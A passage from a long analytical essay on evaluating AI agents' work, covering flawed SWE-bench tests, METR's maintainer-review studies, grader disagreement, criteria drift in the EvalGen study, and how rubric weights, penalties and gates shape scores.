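OpenAI traces these faults to the purpose of developers' tests. A developer who has just written get_annotation will naturally write a test that calls it. This works well within the project, because the function exists and the test will fail if someone later breaks it. If the developer had chosen another name, the test would use that name. The test was written to accompany one particular fix, but the benchmark applies it to fixes by agents that never saw the original.

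Such tests could leave things out because the project's maintainers also reviewed the patch. They read it, asked questions about it and perhaps sent it back several times. In the benchmark nobody reads the patch, so the tests also have to check what the maintainers would have checked.

The same tests can therefore be both too strict and too lenient. An acceptable patch for the pylint issue could use any sensible function names and files, but only patches that share one developer's choices pass the tests. Some of the patches that pass may still be ones that no maintainer would want.

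Listing the reference solution's details, such as function names, in the instructions makes the marking fairer, but it also changes the task from designing a solution to filling in someone else's design. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the lists in SWE-Bench Pro often include details that no test checks.

Tests written specially for the evaluation may avoid some of these faults. Datacurve, which built a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks at random from it and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro. It ran ten model configurations three times on every task and had a judge model decide whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, while the rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

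Datacurve has an obvious interest in this comparison, a judge model can be wrong, and 30 tasks are not many, but the difference is large. If it is roughly right, a supplier can write tests that reliably identify working code, and much of the trouble with SWE-bench and its successor comes from reusing tests that developers wrote for another purpose. That would count against the strongest form of the bottleneck argument, at least when the only question is whether the code works.

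### Working code and acceptable code

Code works if it resolves the issue and breaks nothing else, and it is acceptable if the project's maintainers would merge it. They may also want the patch to be short, readable and documented, and to follow the conventions of the surrounding code, since they will have to maintain it for years.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the gap between passing the benchmark's tests and meeting maintainers' standards for merging. METR recruited active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's issues. They worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

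METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the merged human ones would score 100%.

With this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The result was similar when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being ready.

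The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Only the third reason concerns code that worked but was not acceptable. The first two describe false passes, in which the code did not work and the tests missed it.

The tests also did not capture differences in code quality between models. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches (60, 61 and 63). Yet METR found that Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5's code was substantially weaker in quality than that of the Anthropic models.

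The maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 human patches that had already been merged, which is a problem for using maintainers' decisions as the ground truth. Most of the human patches were close, with about 85% rated at least 80% of the way to the maintainers' standard. But whether to merge a nearly ready patch is partly a matter of taste, and experts in many fields disagree over such decisions.

METR's adjustment treats this as noise that affects human and AI patches equally. If some maintainers accepted a patch because they recognised that their project had already merged it, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide. But the maintainers were also told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because a project would normally ask for tests.

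METR interprets the gap cautiously. The models had a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, so the study does not compare people and AI on equal terms. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally run on a patch, and some of the issues were years old. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and the gap could be different for later models. The acceptance rate also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant among models that were the best of their time.

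METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, looks more closely at what passing patches can lack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

Four of the 15 patches had passed all the tests. None of them included adequate tests of its own, three had faults in their documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar rules, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch ready, about a third of the time the original work took. Each of the 15 patches had at least three kinds of fault, so none would have been ready even if METR had ignored missing tests, as its later study did.

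Four patches are far too few to give a rate, and METR calls its time estimates very rough. Both projects are large and mature, with strict rules about documentation and testing. Someone who needs a script to rename a folder of photographs would not care about most of the faults METR recorded, and would accept the same code that the maintainers would reject. METR adds that standards could change if agents do more of the writing and reviewing. As the third premise of the bottleneck argument holds, the acceptable set therefore depends on who takes over the code and what they plan to do with it, and no test of the program's behaviour contains that information.

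### How often tests reject good patches

METR's main result assumes that the tests in SWE-bench Verified never reject a patch that maintainers would merge. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported serious faults in 82 tasks of the same benchmark.

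Part of the explanation is that OpenAI audited only the tasks that a strong model often failed, and broken tasks are more common among those. The known rate for the whole benchmark is 16.4%. If the sample was random, one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

This does not settle the matter, because METR's 31 patches had also failed, so one would expect broken tasks to be common among them too. But some of the models in METR's study were much weaker than o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, failed many tasks because it could not do them, so the tests were responsible for a smaller share of the failures. METR's three projects also do not include pylint or sympy, the sources of OpenAI's two main examples.

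The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject working code, while METR counted failed patches that maintainers would merge. Suppose an agent's patch for the pylint issue produces the right diagrams, but its code is clumsy and has no function called get_annotation. By OpenAI's standard, the tests have rejected a correct solution. A maintainer would refuse the patch because of the clumsy code, so failing it was the right result by METR's standard, even though the missing function name was a bad reason to fail it. The maintainers turned down many patches that had passed every test, so they would probably have turned down many working patches that had failed one.

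METR's 24.2-point gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Correcting for the one case in 27 barely changed the result, but if maintainers would actually merge 19% of the patches that failed the tests, the adjusted gap would shrink by roughly half.

Selection also affects which kind of fault an audit finds. An audit that starts from failed attempts, like the physics audit, will mostly miss false passes. Random samples avoid this problem, but the two audits of SWE-Bench Pro that used them got opposite results. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found lenient tests more often than strict ones, while Datacurve found that the tests rejected correct patches more often than they accepted wrong ones. Both relied on a language model's judgment of the code.

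OpenAI also argues in its second audit that better models make such faults easier to find. In 2024 the best agents failed about two thirds of SWE-bench Verified, so Anthropic's rule of suspecting any task that no strong model passes would have been of little use. Models can now also do much of the checking. An agent can run the tests, compare them with the instructions and examine hundreds of attempts far faster than engineers could.

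On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents and the engineers agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. An agent can spot an overly strict test by comparing it with the instructions, because the extra requirement is in the code, but a reviewer needs an idea of what the finished feature should do to notice that a check is missing.

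## Experts who disagree and criteria that change during grading

Two reviewers can each have a clear idea of what finished work should look like and still disagree, as when METR's maintainers rejected patches that their own projects had already merged. Experts also change their minds, sometimes while they are still grading. Both problems make it harder to define what counts as correct by asking an expert and writing down the answer. How much harder depends on why the verdicts differ, because a better-written criterion removes some causes but not others.

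### Why two graders reach different verdicts

Suppose two experienced buyers grade the same briefing on the supply contract against the criterion "gives the head of purchasing enough information to decide". One passes it and the other fails it.

One of them may have made a mistake, which is called *rater error*. For example, she may have missed the notice deadline at the top of the second page and would change her verdict if someone pointed it out.

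The criterion may be *vague*. Both buyers noticed that the briefing has a single sentence about the supplier's late deliveries, but the criterion does not specify whether one sentence is enough.

The buyers may be *missing context*. Late deliveries do little harm if the laboratory keeps three months of stock, and one sentence about them is enough, but they could be the deciding factor if it keeps none. The folder does not include the stock level, so each buyer has assumed one.

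Two experts may also have a *principled disagreement*, in which neither would change her verdict after a second reading. They know the same facts and interpret the criterion the same way, but one believes that a briefing must include the arguments against its recommendation, while the other thinks that this only burdens a busy manager.

All four causes of disagreement look the same in a spreadsheet of marks. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes this point about human labelling in general, drawing on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. It divides the causes slightly differently, into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator, and argues that each needs its own remedy. It also warns against treating agreement as proof of quality. Two buyers may agree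 because they misunderstand the criterion in the same way.

Rewording a criterion helps most when the criterion is vague. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example from language research, where annotators must label "Berlin" in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Some will label it a place and others an organisation. One line in the guidelines on how to label city names that stand for governments would resolve the disagreement. The buyers' criterion could likewise require the share of deliveries that arrived late over the past two years.

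A precise criterion can still be a bad one. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) imagine a guideline that requires raters to call a comment derogatory if it contains any word from a fixed list. Raters would have no reason to disagree, but a poor list would still produce poor labels.

Writing down missing context also helps, provided someone knows it. Guerdan and colleagues ask whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, whereas a Dutch reader may know the word as a slur from the Second World War. Saying who wrote the sentence and to whom would probably settle the question. But the person who writes the rubric may not know this, just as an outside supplier would not know the laboratory's stock level.

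Clear wording prevents some rater errors, but not lapses of attention, for which the usual remedy is a second look. It also cannot remove principled disagreement. A rule that every briefing must include the opposing case would make the two buyers' marks agree, but only because the rule's author had taken one buyer's side. That may be proper inside a company, where the head of purchasing is entitled to say what she wants to read, but nobody has that authority over a public benchmark.

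### How much disagreement is principled

The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed their conflicting labels to find out why they disagreed. Some labels were errors, which they corrected. They marked others "orthogonal", meaning that they had chosen different labels but considered both correct. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. The annotators read the comment differently, but usually accepted that the other reading was valid.

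A low rate of agreement can greatly overstate how far people's views differ, but in other cases the differences are real and large. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists graded 360 responses that four language models wrote to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same instructions and the same calibrated rubric with eight factors. The study measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when scores vary because the responses differ and near 0 when they vary because the raters do. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40.

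The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit disorder. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to clinical work. One put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and a third gave most weight to the patient's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a compromise that matches nobody's professional view. If one psychiatrist gives a response 1 and another gives it 5, a system trained on the average learns from a score of 3, which neither of them considers correct.

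The conclusion that the disagreement is principled goes a little further than the evidence. The psychiatrists saw single exchanges without any patient history, and the paper notes that the same response may help one user and harm another. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from missing context, with each psychiatrist imagining a different patient. The intraclass correlation also falls when the responses are all of similar quality, although that would not explain a consistent gap of 1.69 points. Three psychiatrists are enough to show that experts can differ in this way, but too few to show how often they do.

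The two bankers in Dücker and colleagues' study, by contrast, agreed on more than 90% of verdicts. The figures are not directly comparable, because percentage agreement is a more generous measure than an intraclass correlation. The tasks also differed, since the bankers decided whether a file met a particular requirement, such as showing a stated figure, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities. Breaking a judgment into concrete requirements probably makes graders agree more, but it may also shift the disagreement to the earlier choice of which requirements to include.

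### Forced choice and response sets

To calibrate a judge model, evaluators usually have several people grade each output. The most common verdict becomes the *gold label*, and the judge model earns a point each time it matches that label. This procedure assumes each output has one correct verdict. Guerdan and colleagues show that when more than one verdict is reasonable, a condition called *indeterminacy*, how evaluators pose the question can determine the answer.

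*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares two ways of asking raters for a verdict. Under *forced choice*, a rater must pick one option. Under *response sets*, a rater marks every option that seems reasonable, so someone who could defend either verdict on a briefing marks both "pass" and "fail".

Suppose that 20 of 100 raters think only "pass" is reasonable, 20 think only "fail" is, and 60 find both reasonable. If the 60 have to choose, they may give the agent the benefit of the doubt, or they may think that doubtful work should not pass. The table shows how many of the 100 raters answer "pass" if 90% of the 60 choose it and if 10% do.

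| Raters' view | Number | "Pass" answers if 90% lean to pass | "Pass" answers if 10% lean to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "pass" is reasonable | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only "fail" is reasonable | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 26 |

Every rater has the same view of the briefing in both cases, but the gold label is "pass" by 74 to 26 in one and "fail" by 74 to 26 in the other. With response sets, 80 raters accept "pass" and 80 accept "fail" in both cases.

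If *f* is the share of the undecided raters who lean to "pass", the forced-choice result is

share answering "pass" = 0.2 + 0.6 × *f*

The general version is in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper:

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

Here *θ* is the distribution of views that raters would hold on careful reflection, *E* contains the probabilities that a rater mistakenly reports a different set of options, *F* contains the probabilities of choosing each option from a given set, and *O* is the distribution of answers that the evaluator sees. The example has no such mistakes, so *E* can be left out.

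An evaluator who has only *O* cannot work back to *θ*, because infinitely many sets of views fit the same answers. A result of 74 to 26 could come from the raters in the table. It could equally come from 74 people who would accept only "pass" and 26 who would accept only "fail", which is a deep division rather than an open question.

This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge model. Suppose raters favor "pass" by 74 to 26, so "pass" becomes the gold label. One judge model accepts both verdicts as reasonable, as most of the raters do, but answers "fail" when forced to choose. Another accepts only "pass". Checked against the gold label, the first model is wrong and the second is right. Guerdan and colleagues propose instead comparing how often the raters and the model accept each verdict. Suppose the raters' rates are 0.8 for "pass" and 0.8 for "fail". The first model's rates are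 1 and 1, which gives a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The second model's are 1 and 0, which gives 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, so the first model now scores better.

They tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as rating a text's relevance, factual consistency or toxicity. For each way of measuring agreement with people, they picked the model that scored best. They then checked how well it decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated how many outputs have a given property. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice methods performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

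That figure is the worst case, and part of the experiment is a simulation. The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so nobody knows which other options the human raters would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues could ask the judge models both for a single choice and for every option they would accept, and found that the models broke ties between acceptable options very differently. On one task about fluency, the chance that a model which had chosen the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from about 10% to 53% across models. The researchers then assumed a range of such values for people. If people break ties much as the judge models do, the harm would be smaller. The researchers also assumed that all raters who hold the same view of an output break ties in the same proportions, which would be false for a panel with one strict member and one lenient member.

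The remedies take little work compared with writing a rubric. Evaluators can collect both kinds of answer for about 100 items and use them to correct the rest, an approach that worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. They can also fully specify the rating task by adding a "maybe" option with a clear meaning.

Even with response sets, someone still has to decide whether the briefing passes, since in the example 80% of raters accept "pass" and 80% accept "fail". A company that would be stuck with a bad renewal for three years might pass only work for which nearly all raters accept "pass" and few accept "fail". For a first draft that a buyer will revise anyway, it might require only that most raters accept "pass".

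### The EvalGen study and criteria drift

A single grader can also change her criteria as she grades. The term for this, *criteria drift*, comes from a 2024 study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

A developer gives EvalGen a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, and the developer deletes, edits or adds to them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as short programs or as instructions for a judge model. While these run, the developer grades some of the outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades.

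The researchers recruited nine practitioners through Twitter who had all built products with language models. Each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while talking aloud. GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced the outputs for the supplied task, which was to find up to three well-known people, organisations or other named things in each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each one, without extracting hashtags. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them also changed the task.

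Most participants started by asking for suggested criteria. Two graded first and were glad they did. One of them said grading had revealed rules that were not in the prompt. Another participant, who had not graded first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, at first failed any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs repeated a hashtag such as #Nike while others wrote "Nike", and had to decide for the first time whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see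 it," this participant said. One participant twice failed outputs that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

The researchers conclude that people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria, so neither can come first. They also conclude that some criteria depend on the particular outputs people have seen, and nobody could define them independently of those outputs. They doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and a different model would behave differently. They compare this with courts, which keep refining a legal standard as new cases arrive.

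The evidence for the first conclusion is good, at least for people who are new to a task. The participants graded someone else's task, with no customer and no decision that depended on the result, so they had little to base their criteria on except the outputs. A head of purchasing who has read contract briefings for ten years might change her criteria much less. The study has no comparison group of people who prepared carefully before seeing any outputs. Participants also did not grade the same outputs twice, so the study cannot measure how often their verdicts would have changed by chance.

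Some of its findings suggest the opposite. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched what they wanted, and one found that the list already covered everything. GPT-4 wrote these suggestions from the prompt, without the participants' grades. Participants also deleted criteria without complaint when EvalGen could not find a good check for them, so some criteria changed because of the tool's limits rather than a better understanding of the task.

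### Whether expert judgments change over time

Later studies have examined people's judgments over longer periods, though they do not repeat the EvalGen design. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, participants rated six ideas from an AI system and one from a recent human paper in their field. They did not know in advance that the human idea would be the same both times. They scored every idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

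The researchers often gave the repeated idea quite a different mark the second time. The intraclass correlation between rounds was 0.59, and a change in an individual's mark would have had to be about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. The average mark rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The weight the researchers gave each dimension in their overall mark stayed stable.

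Despite the paper's title, this looks more like rater error than criteria drift. The researchers seem to have wanted the same qualities in both rounds but judged differently how strongly the idea showed them. A written standard could still work if several people graded each output. But the study could not have detected most of the changes EvalGen's participants made to their criteria, because it gave the researchers a fixed list of eight dimensions that they could not add to or redefine.

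Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of ratings to tune the system that selected the AI ideas. The newly selected ideas got better marks in the second round, but the improvement disappeared after adjusting for the change in marks for the repeated idea. They take this as a warning against tuning a system to ratings from a single moment. The warning is sensible, but the adjustment relies on one idea per person and on an average shift that may be zero, so the improvement is uncertain but not ruled out.

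Using the work may also change people's verdict on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a language model's answers in their own conversations, 182 in all over two weeks, and later rated them again. Some changed their ratings after trying the advice, such as by cooking from a recipe the model had written. Others did so after checking the answer elsewhere or remembering more about the situation in which they had asked. Trust in the answers showed the clearest change. The study was small, but the effect of using the work matters for evaluating agents too. The head of purchasing may be satisfied with a briefing until she takes it into a negotiation and the supplier asks about a clause it left out, an omission she would not have discovered by grading the briefing at her desk.

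### From drift to the limits of a written standard

Husain and Shankar, like others who make the bottleneck argument, use criteria drift to support the view that nobody can write a complete standard in advance. The inference needs several steps:

1. People revise their criteria when they see outputs.
2. The revised criteria are closer to what those people want from the work.
3. The same people could not have reached them by thinking harder beforehand.
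4. New outputs keep prompting further revisions.
5. So a standard written before anyone sees the outputs will always be incomplete.

The EvalGen study directly supports the first step, but its examples give mixed support for the second. The participant who had to decide about hashtags was filling a real gap in the criteria. The two who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict for the purpose, or they may have got used to a weak model's mistakes. The session record looks the same either way, but one could tell which happened by showing the participants clean outputs from a stronger model and asking whether "most" was still good enough.

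That example also shows that "drift" can mean two different things. Sometimes a grader discovers a requirement that she had all along. If a briefing quotes prices from an invoice that does not exist, the head of purchasing will add a criterion that every figure must come from the documents, and will say that she always wanted this. Her standard is the same as before, but her first draft of the criteria left part of it out. At other times the standard itself changes, so even a complete draft would have gone out of date. This happens when she reads three thorough summaries and decides that she would prefer a short one.

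Nobody has properly tested the third step. A direct test would give one group of experts ample time to write criteria without seeing outputs, have a second group write theirs after grading, and compare how well each rubric predicts users' decisions about new work. Neither the EvalGen researchers nor Zhang and colleagues did this. It is also unclear what counts as writing criteria "in advance", because a buyer who has read two hundred briefings by junior colleagues has already been through much criteria drift before an agent writes its first one. She will foresee the mistakes people make but may not foresee the invented invoice, because junior colleagues rarely make one up.

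As for the fourth step, a 40-minute session cannot show whether revisions go on forever. The comparison with courts offers some support, but courts also settle most cases under rules that have not changed for years. The practical question is how quickly revisions become rare. If the first 20 outputs lead to six changes and the next 200 lead to one, the standard is still incomplete, but this hardly affects the scores.

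The evidence therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a team should expect reading outputs to reveal errors in its first written standard. This still helps the bottleneck argument, but it does not by itself show that the eventual users must do the reading. A supplier who has graded thousands of contract briefings may already know most of the common requirements. The supplier is at a disadvantage when a revision depends on what a particular company wants, as with the preference for a shorter summary.

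### Writing criteria before or after seeing outputs

RubricBench hides model outputs from the people who write its criteria. Criteria written after seeing the outputs might be fitted to whatever the model produced, and a standard lowered to match a model's performance cannot measure that performance. The relaxed rule about proper nouns may be an example.

Basing criteria on outputs can also favour one agent over another, even if nobody lowers a standard. Suppose one agent's briefings often omit the notice deadline and misread the cap on prices, while another's overlook the second amendment and invent delivery figures. A team that reads only the first agent's briefings will write criteria about the deadline and the cap. The second agent will then score higher, although its briefings are no better.

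Writing the criteria before seeing any outputs prevents both problems, but it also means the team can't learn from the outputs what the criteria should cover. If nobody imagined that an agent would invent an invoice, briefings with invented invoices can pass. Good work that nobody foresaw can fail. For example, an agent might find a clause that lets the company leave the contract early, but earn no credit for it because the rubric covers only the renewal options. Writing the criteria first also doesn't address principled disagreement, because the author's own view of a good briefing shapes the criteria whether or not she has seen the outputs.

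The other response is to let the criteria change but keep a record of the changes. The team numbers each version of the rubric, reports every score with its version, and regrades the old outputs whenever the rubric changes. This preserves what the team has learned and makes the current scores comparable, since all agents are graded on the same criteria.

When criteria change during grading, scores from different versions are not directly comparable. If an agent scored 75% under the first version and 70% under the third, a manager can't tell whether it has improved unless someone regrades the earlier work. Regrading costs little with a judge model, but experts have to be paid again after each revision. Regrading makes the scores consistent, but if the new criteria came from one agent's faults, applying them to every agent's old outputs preserves the bias.

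Regrading earlier work against a new criterion can be unfair if the criterion was not in the agent's instructions. If the head of purchasing decides in March that briefings should be one page long, regrading January's two-page briefings would fail agents that did exactly what she asked. The sympy tests that checked for changes nobody had described had the same fault. Regrading is fair for requirements a competent agent should have inferred, such as not inventing figures. For other requirements, the team has to change the instructions and run the agents again.

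Using a model as the judge adds another source of uncertainty. The abstract of *When Rubrics Backfire* describes natural-looking rubric edits that kept the criteria the same and passed the standard checks, but lowered judge models' accuracy on the material of interest by up to 27.9%. If scores change after a rubric is revised, the cause may therefore be the new wording rather than the new requirement.

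The judge model may have changed as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines how verdicts change when evaluators move to a new version of a judge. The size and even the direction of the shift differed between written proposals and code reviews, and switching to a different family of models was at least as disruptive. Requesting a dated version of a model doesn't fully prevent this, because the provider can still alter the model behind the name. A team that revises its rubric and replaces its judge in the same month can separate the two effects only if it also runs the new judge with the old rubric.

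The two responses can be combined. A team can read outputs from several agents and revise its criteria until changes become rare, then freeze the rubric and grade only outputs that nobody saw while writing it. Machine-learning researchers separate training data from test data for the same reason. The frozen rubric will be fairer for comparing those agents than one based on a single agent's work, and better informed than one written before reading any outputs. It will still miss faults that first appear in a later agent, and the team will then have to choose between keeping the rubric so that scores remain comparable with earlier ones and revising it to count the new faults.

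## How a rubric turns judgments into a score

After a team has finalized its criteria, it still has to decide how much each one counts and how to combine the judgments into a score. These choices favor one side in disagreements between experts, such as whether an omission is worse than an error, even if nobody considered those disagreements when choosing the weights.

### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

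A *holistic* rubric produces one overall mark. An *analytic* rubric produces a separate mark for each of several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. An *atomic* rubric consists of small yes-or-no criteria, such as "gives the last date for notice". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), adapts these types from educational assessment.

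*PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health assistants for patients, scores conversation quality on something close to a holistic scale. The whole conversation gets one mark, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) uses analytic rubrics. A language model picks about five qualities for each type of task, and a judge model scores each step of an agent's work on each quality, from 1 (broken) through 3 (acceptable) to 5 (exemplary). The banking rubrics described earlier, with up to 128 criteria each, are closer to the atomic type.

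Atomic criteria are popular because graders agree on them more often. In *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade open-ended legal answers, Nagl (2026) accepts this but points out that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. If the criterion is "explains the price-rise clause correctly", a briefing with one wrong percentage scores zero, just like a briefing that never mentions the clause.

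Rubrics also differ in what they cover. An outcome rubric covers the finished briefing, while a process rubric covers the transcript, including, for example, whether the agent opened the second amendment. An agent that never opened it might still give the right deadline if the amendment didn't change it. Only a process criterion would catch the omission. But process criteria can fail an agent that reached a good result in a way the rubric's author did not expect.

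### Scoring the contract briefing

Suppose the head of purchasing settles on five yes-or-no criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the renewal deadline correctly | 5 |
| Explains the price-rise clause correctly | 5 |
| Makes a recommendation that follows from the evidence | 3 |
| Keeps to two pages | 2 |
| Invents a contract term | −6 |

A common way to score this is to add the points for every criterion that applies, including the negative one, and divide by the total of the positive points:

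score = points earned ÷ 15

One briefing meets all four positive criteria but includes an invented right to cancel at any time. It earns 15 − 6 = 9 of the 15 possible points and scores 0.60. Another has no invented terms but leaves out the price-rise clause. It earns 10 points and scores 0.67, so it ranks higher. If the penalty were 5 points instead of 6, the two would tie, and if it were 3, the first briefing would score 12/15 = 0.80 and rank higher.

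The head of purchasing could also make the invented term a *gate*, so that any briefing containing one fails outright, whatever its other points.

| Treatment of an invented term | Briefing with the invented term | Briefing without the price-rise clause |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Penalty of 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gate | Fails | 0.67 |

A *threshold* turns the score into a pass or a fail. If the threshold is 0.75, both briefings fail under the larger penalty, but the briefing with the invented term passes under the smaller one.

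Every row uses the same briefings and the same verdicts on them. Only the weights differ, and weights are judgments about what matters. If the head of purchasing would sign a renewal based on the briefing alone, an invented right to cancel could bind the company for three years, so a gate makes sense. If a lawyer checks every term first, a penalty of 3 may be enough. An outsider can do the arithmetic but would have to ask how the company uses the briefing.

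Even a sensible-looking list can have odd weights. In this one, a briefing whose recommendation contradicts its own evidence loses only 3 points and scores 0.80, although the recommendation is what the head of purchasing asked for. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, looked for this problem in 60 expert-written rubrics from two agent benchmarks. For each task, a language model played five specialists who voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the votes allowed a ranking, criteria with more votes tended to carry less weight. On average, a response could fail the essential criterion with the lowest weight and keep 95% of the score. The specialists were simulated and cast only five votes per criterion, so the human experts' weights may have been right in some of the ten rubrics.

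*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning, labels ranges of points to help rubric writers choose weights consistently. Criteria worth 8 to 10 points are "critically important", meaning that a response without them would not adequately address the question, and those worth 4 to 7 are "important".

The denominator also affects the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for every fault avoided and divides by the total points, ignoring their signs. The contract rubric then has a denominator of 21, and the two briefings score 15/21 = 0.71 and 16/21 = 0.76. On a single task, this formula never changes the ranking, because it adds the same constant to every numerator and divides by a larger constant. But it raises every imperfect score, so a fixed pass mark becomes easier to reach. A one-line note that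 meets only the length limit and invents nothing goes from 0.13 to 0.38. Rankings based on averages over many tasks can change, because the formula compresses scores most on tasks with heavy penalties.

### Gates and minimum marks

With an additive score, strength in one quality can make up for failure in another. In an example from Ding, an agent gets 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its weighted average is 3.8, which clears a pass mark of 3.5 even though its reasoning is broken. An agent with marks of 4, 4 and 3 is acceptable throughout but averages only 3.7 with the same weights, so any pass mark that rejects the first agent also rejects this one. Ding's remedy is to set a minimum mark for each quality, such as 3 for reasoning.

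Nagl describes a real case from the exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. A judge model that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee gave them between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for *cardinal errors*, mistakes serious enough to fail an otherwise competent answer. Nobody tested whether a gate, a rule that fails any answer with such an error, would have changed the result, and the judge model would first have had to detect the errors. Nagl adds that examiners disagree about which errors should fail an answer by themselves.

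Gates also make grading mistakes more harmful. If a judge model wrongly reports an invented term in 5% of honest briefings, a penalty of 6 lowers the score of each of those briefings by 0.40 and the average by 0.02. With a gate, all the wrongly flagged briefings fail. A gate therefore suits a serious fault that the grader can detect reliably, but many serious faults are hard to detect.

### HealthBench, PaperBench and Claw-Eval

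HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses flat lists of criteria with penalties, much like the contract rubric. Physicians wrote an average of about 11 criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge model checks them one at a time. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points.

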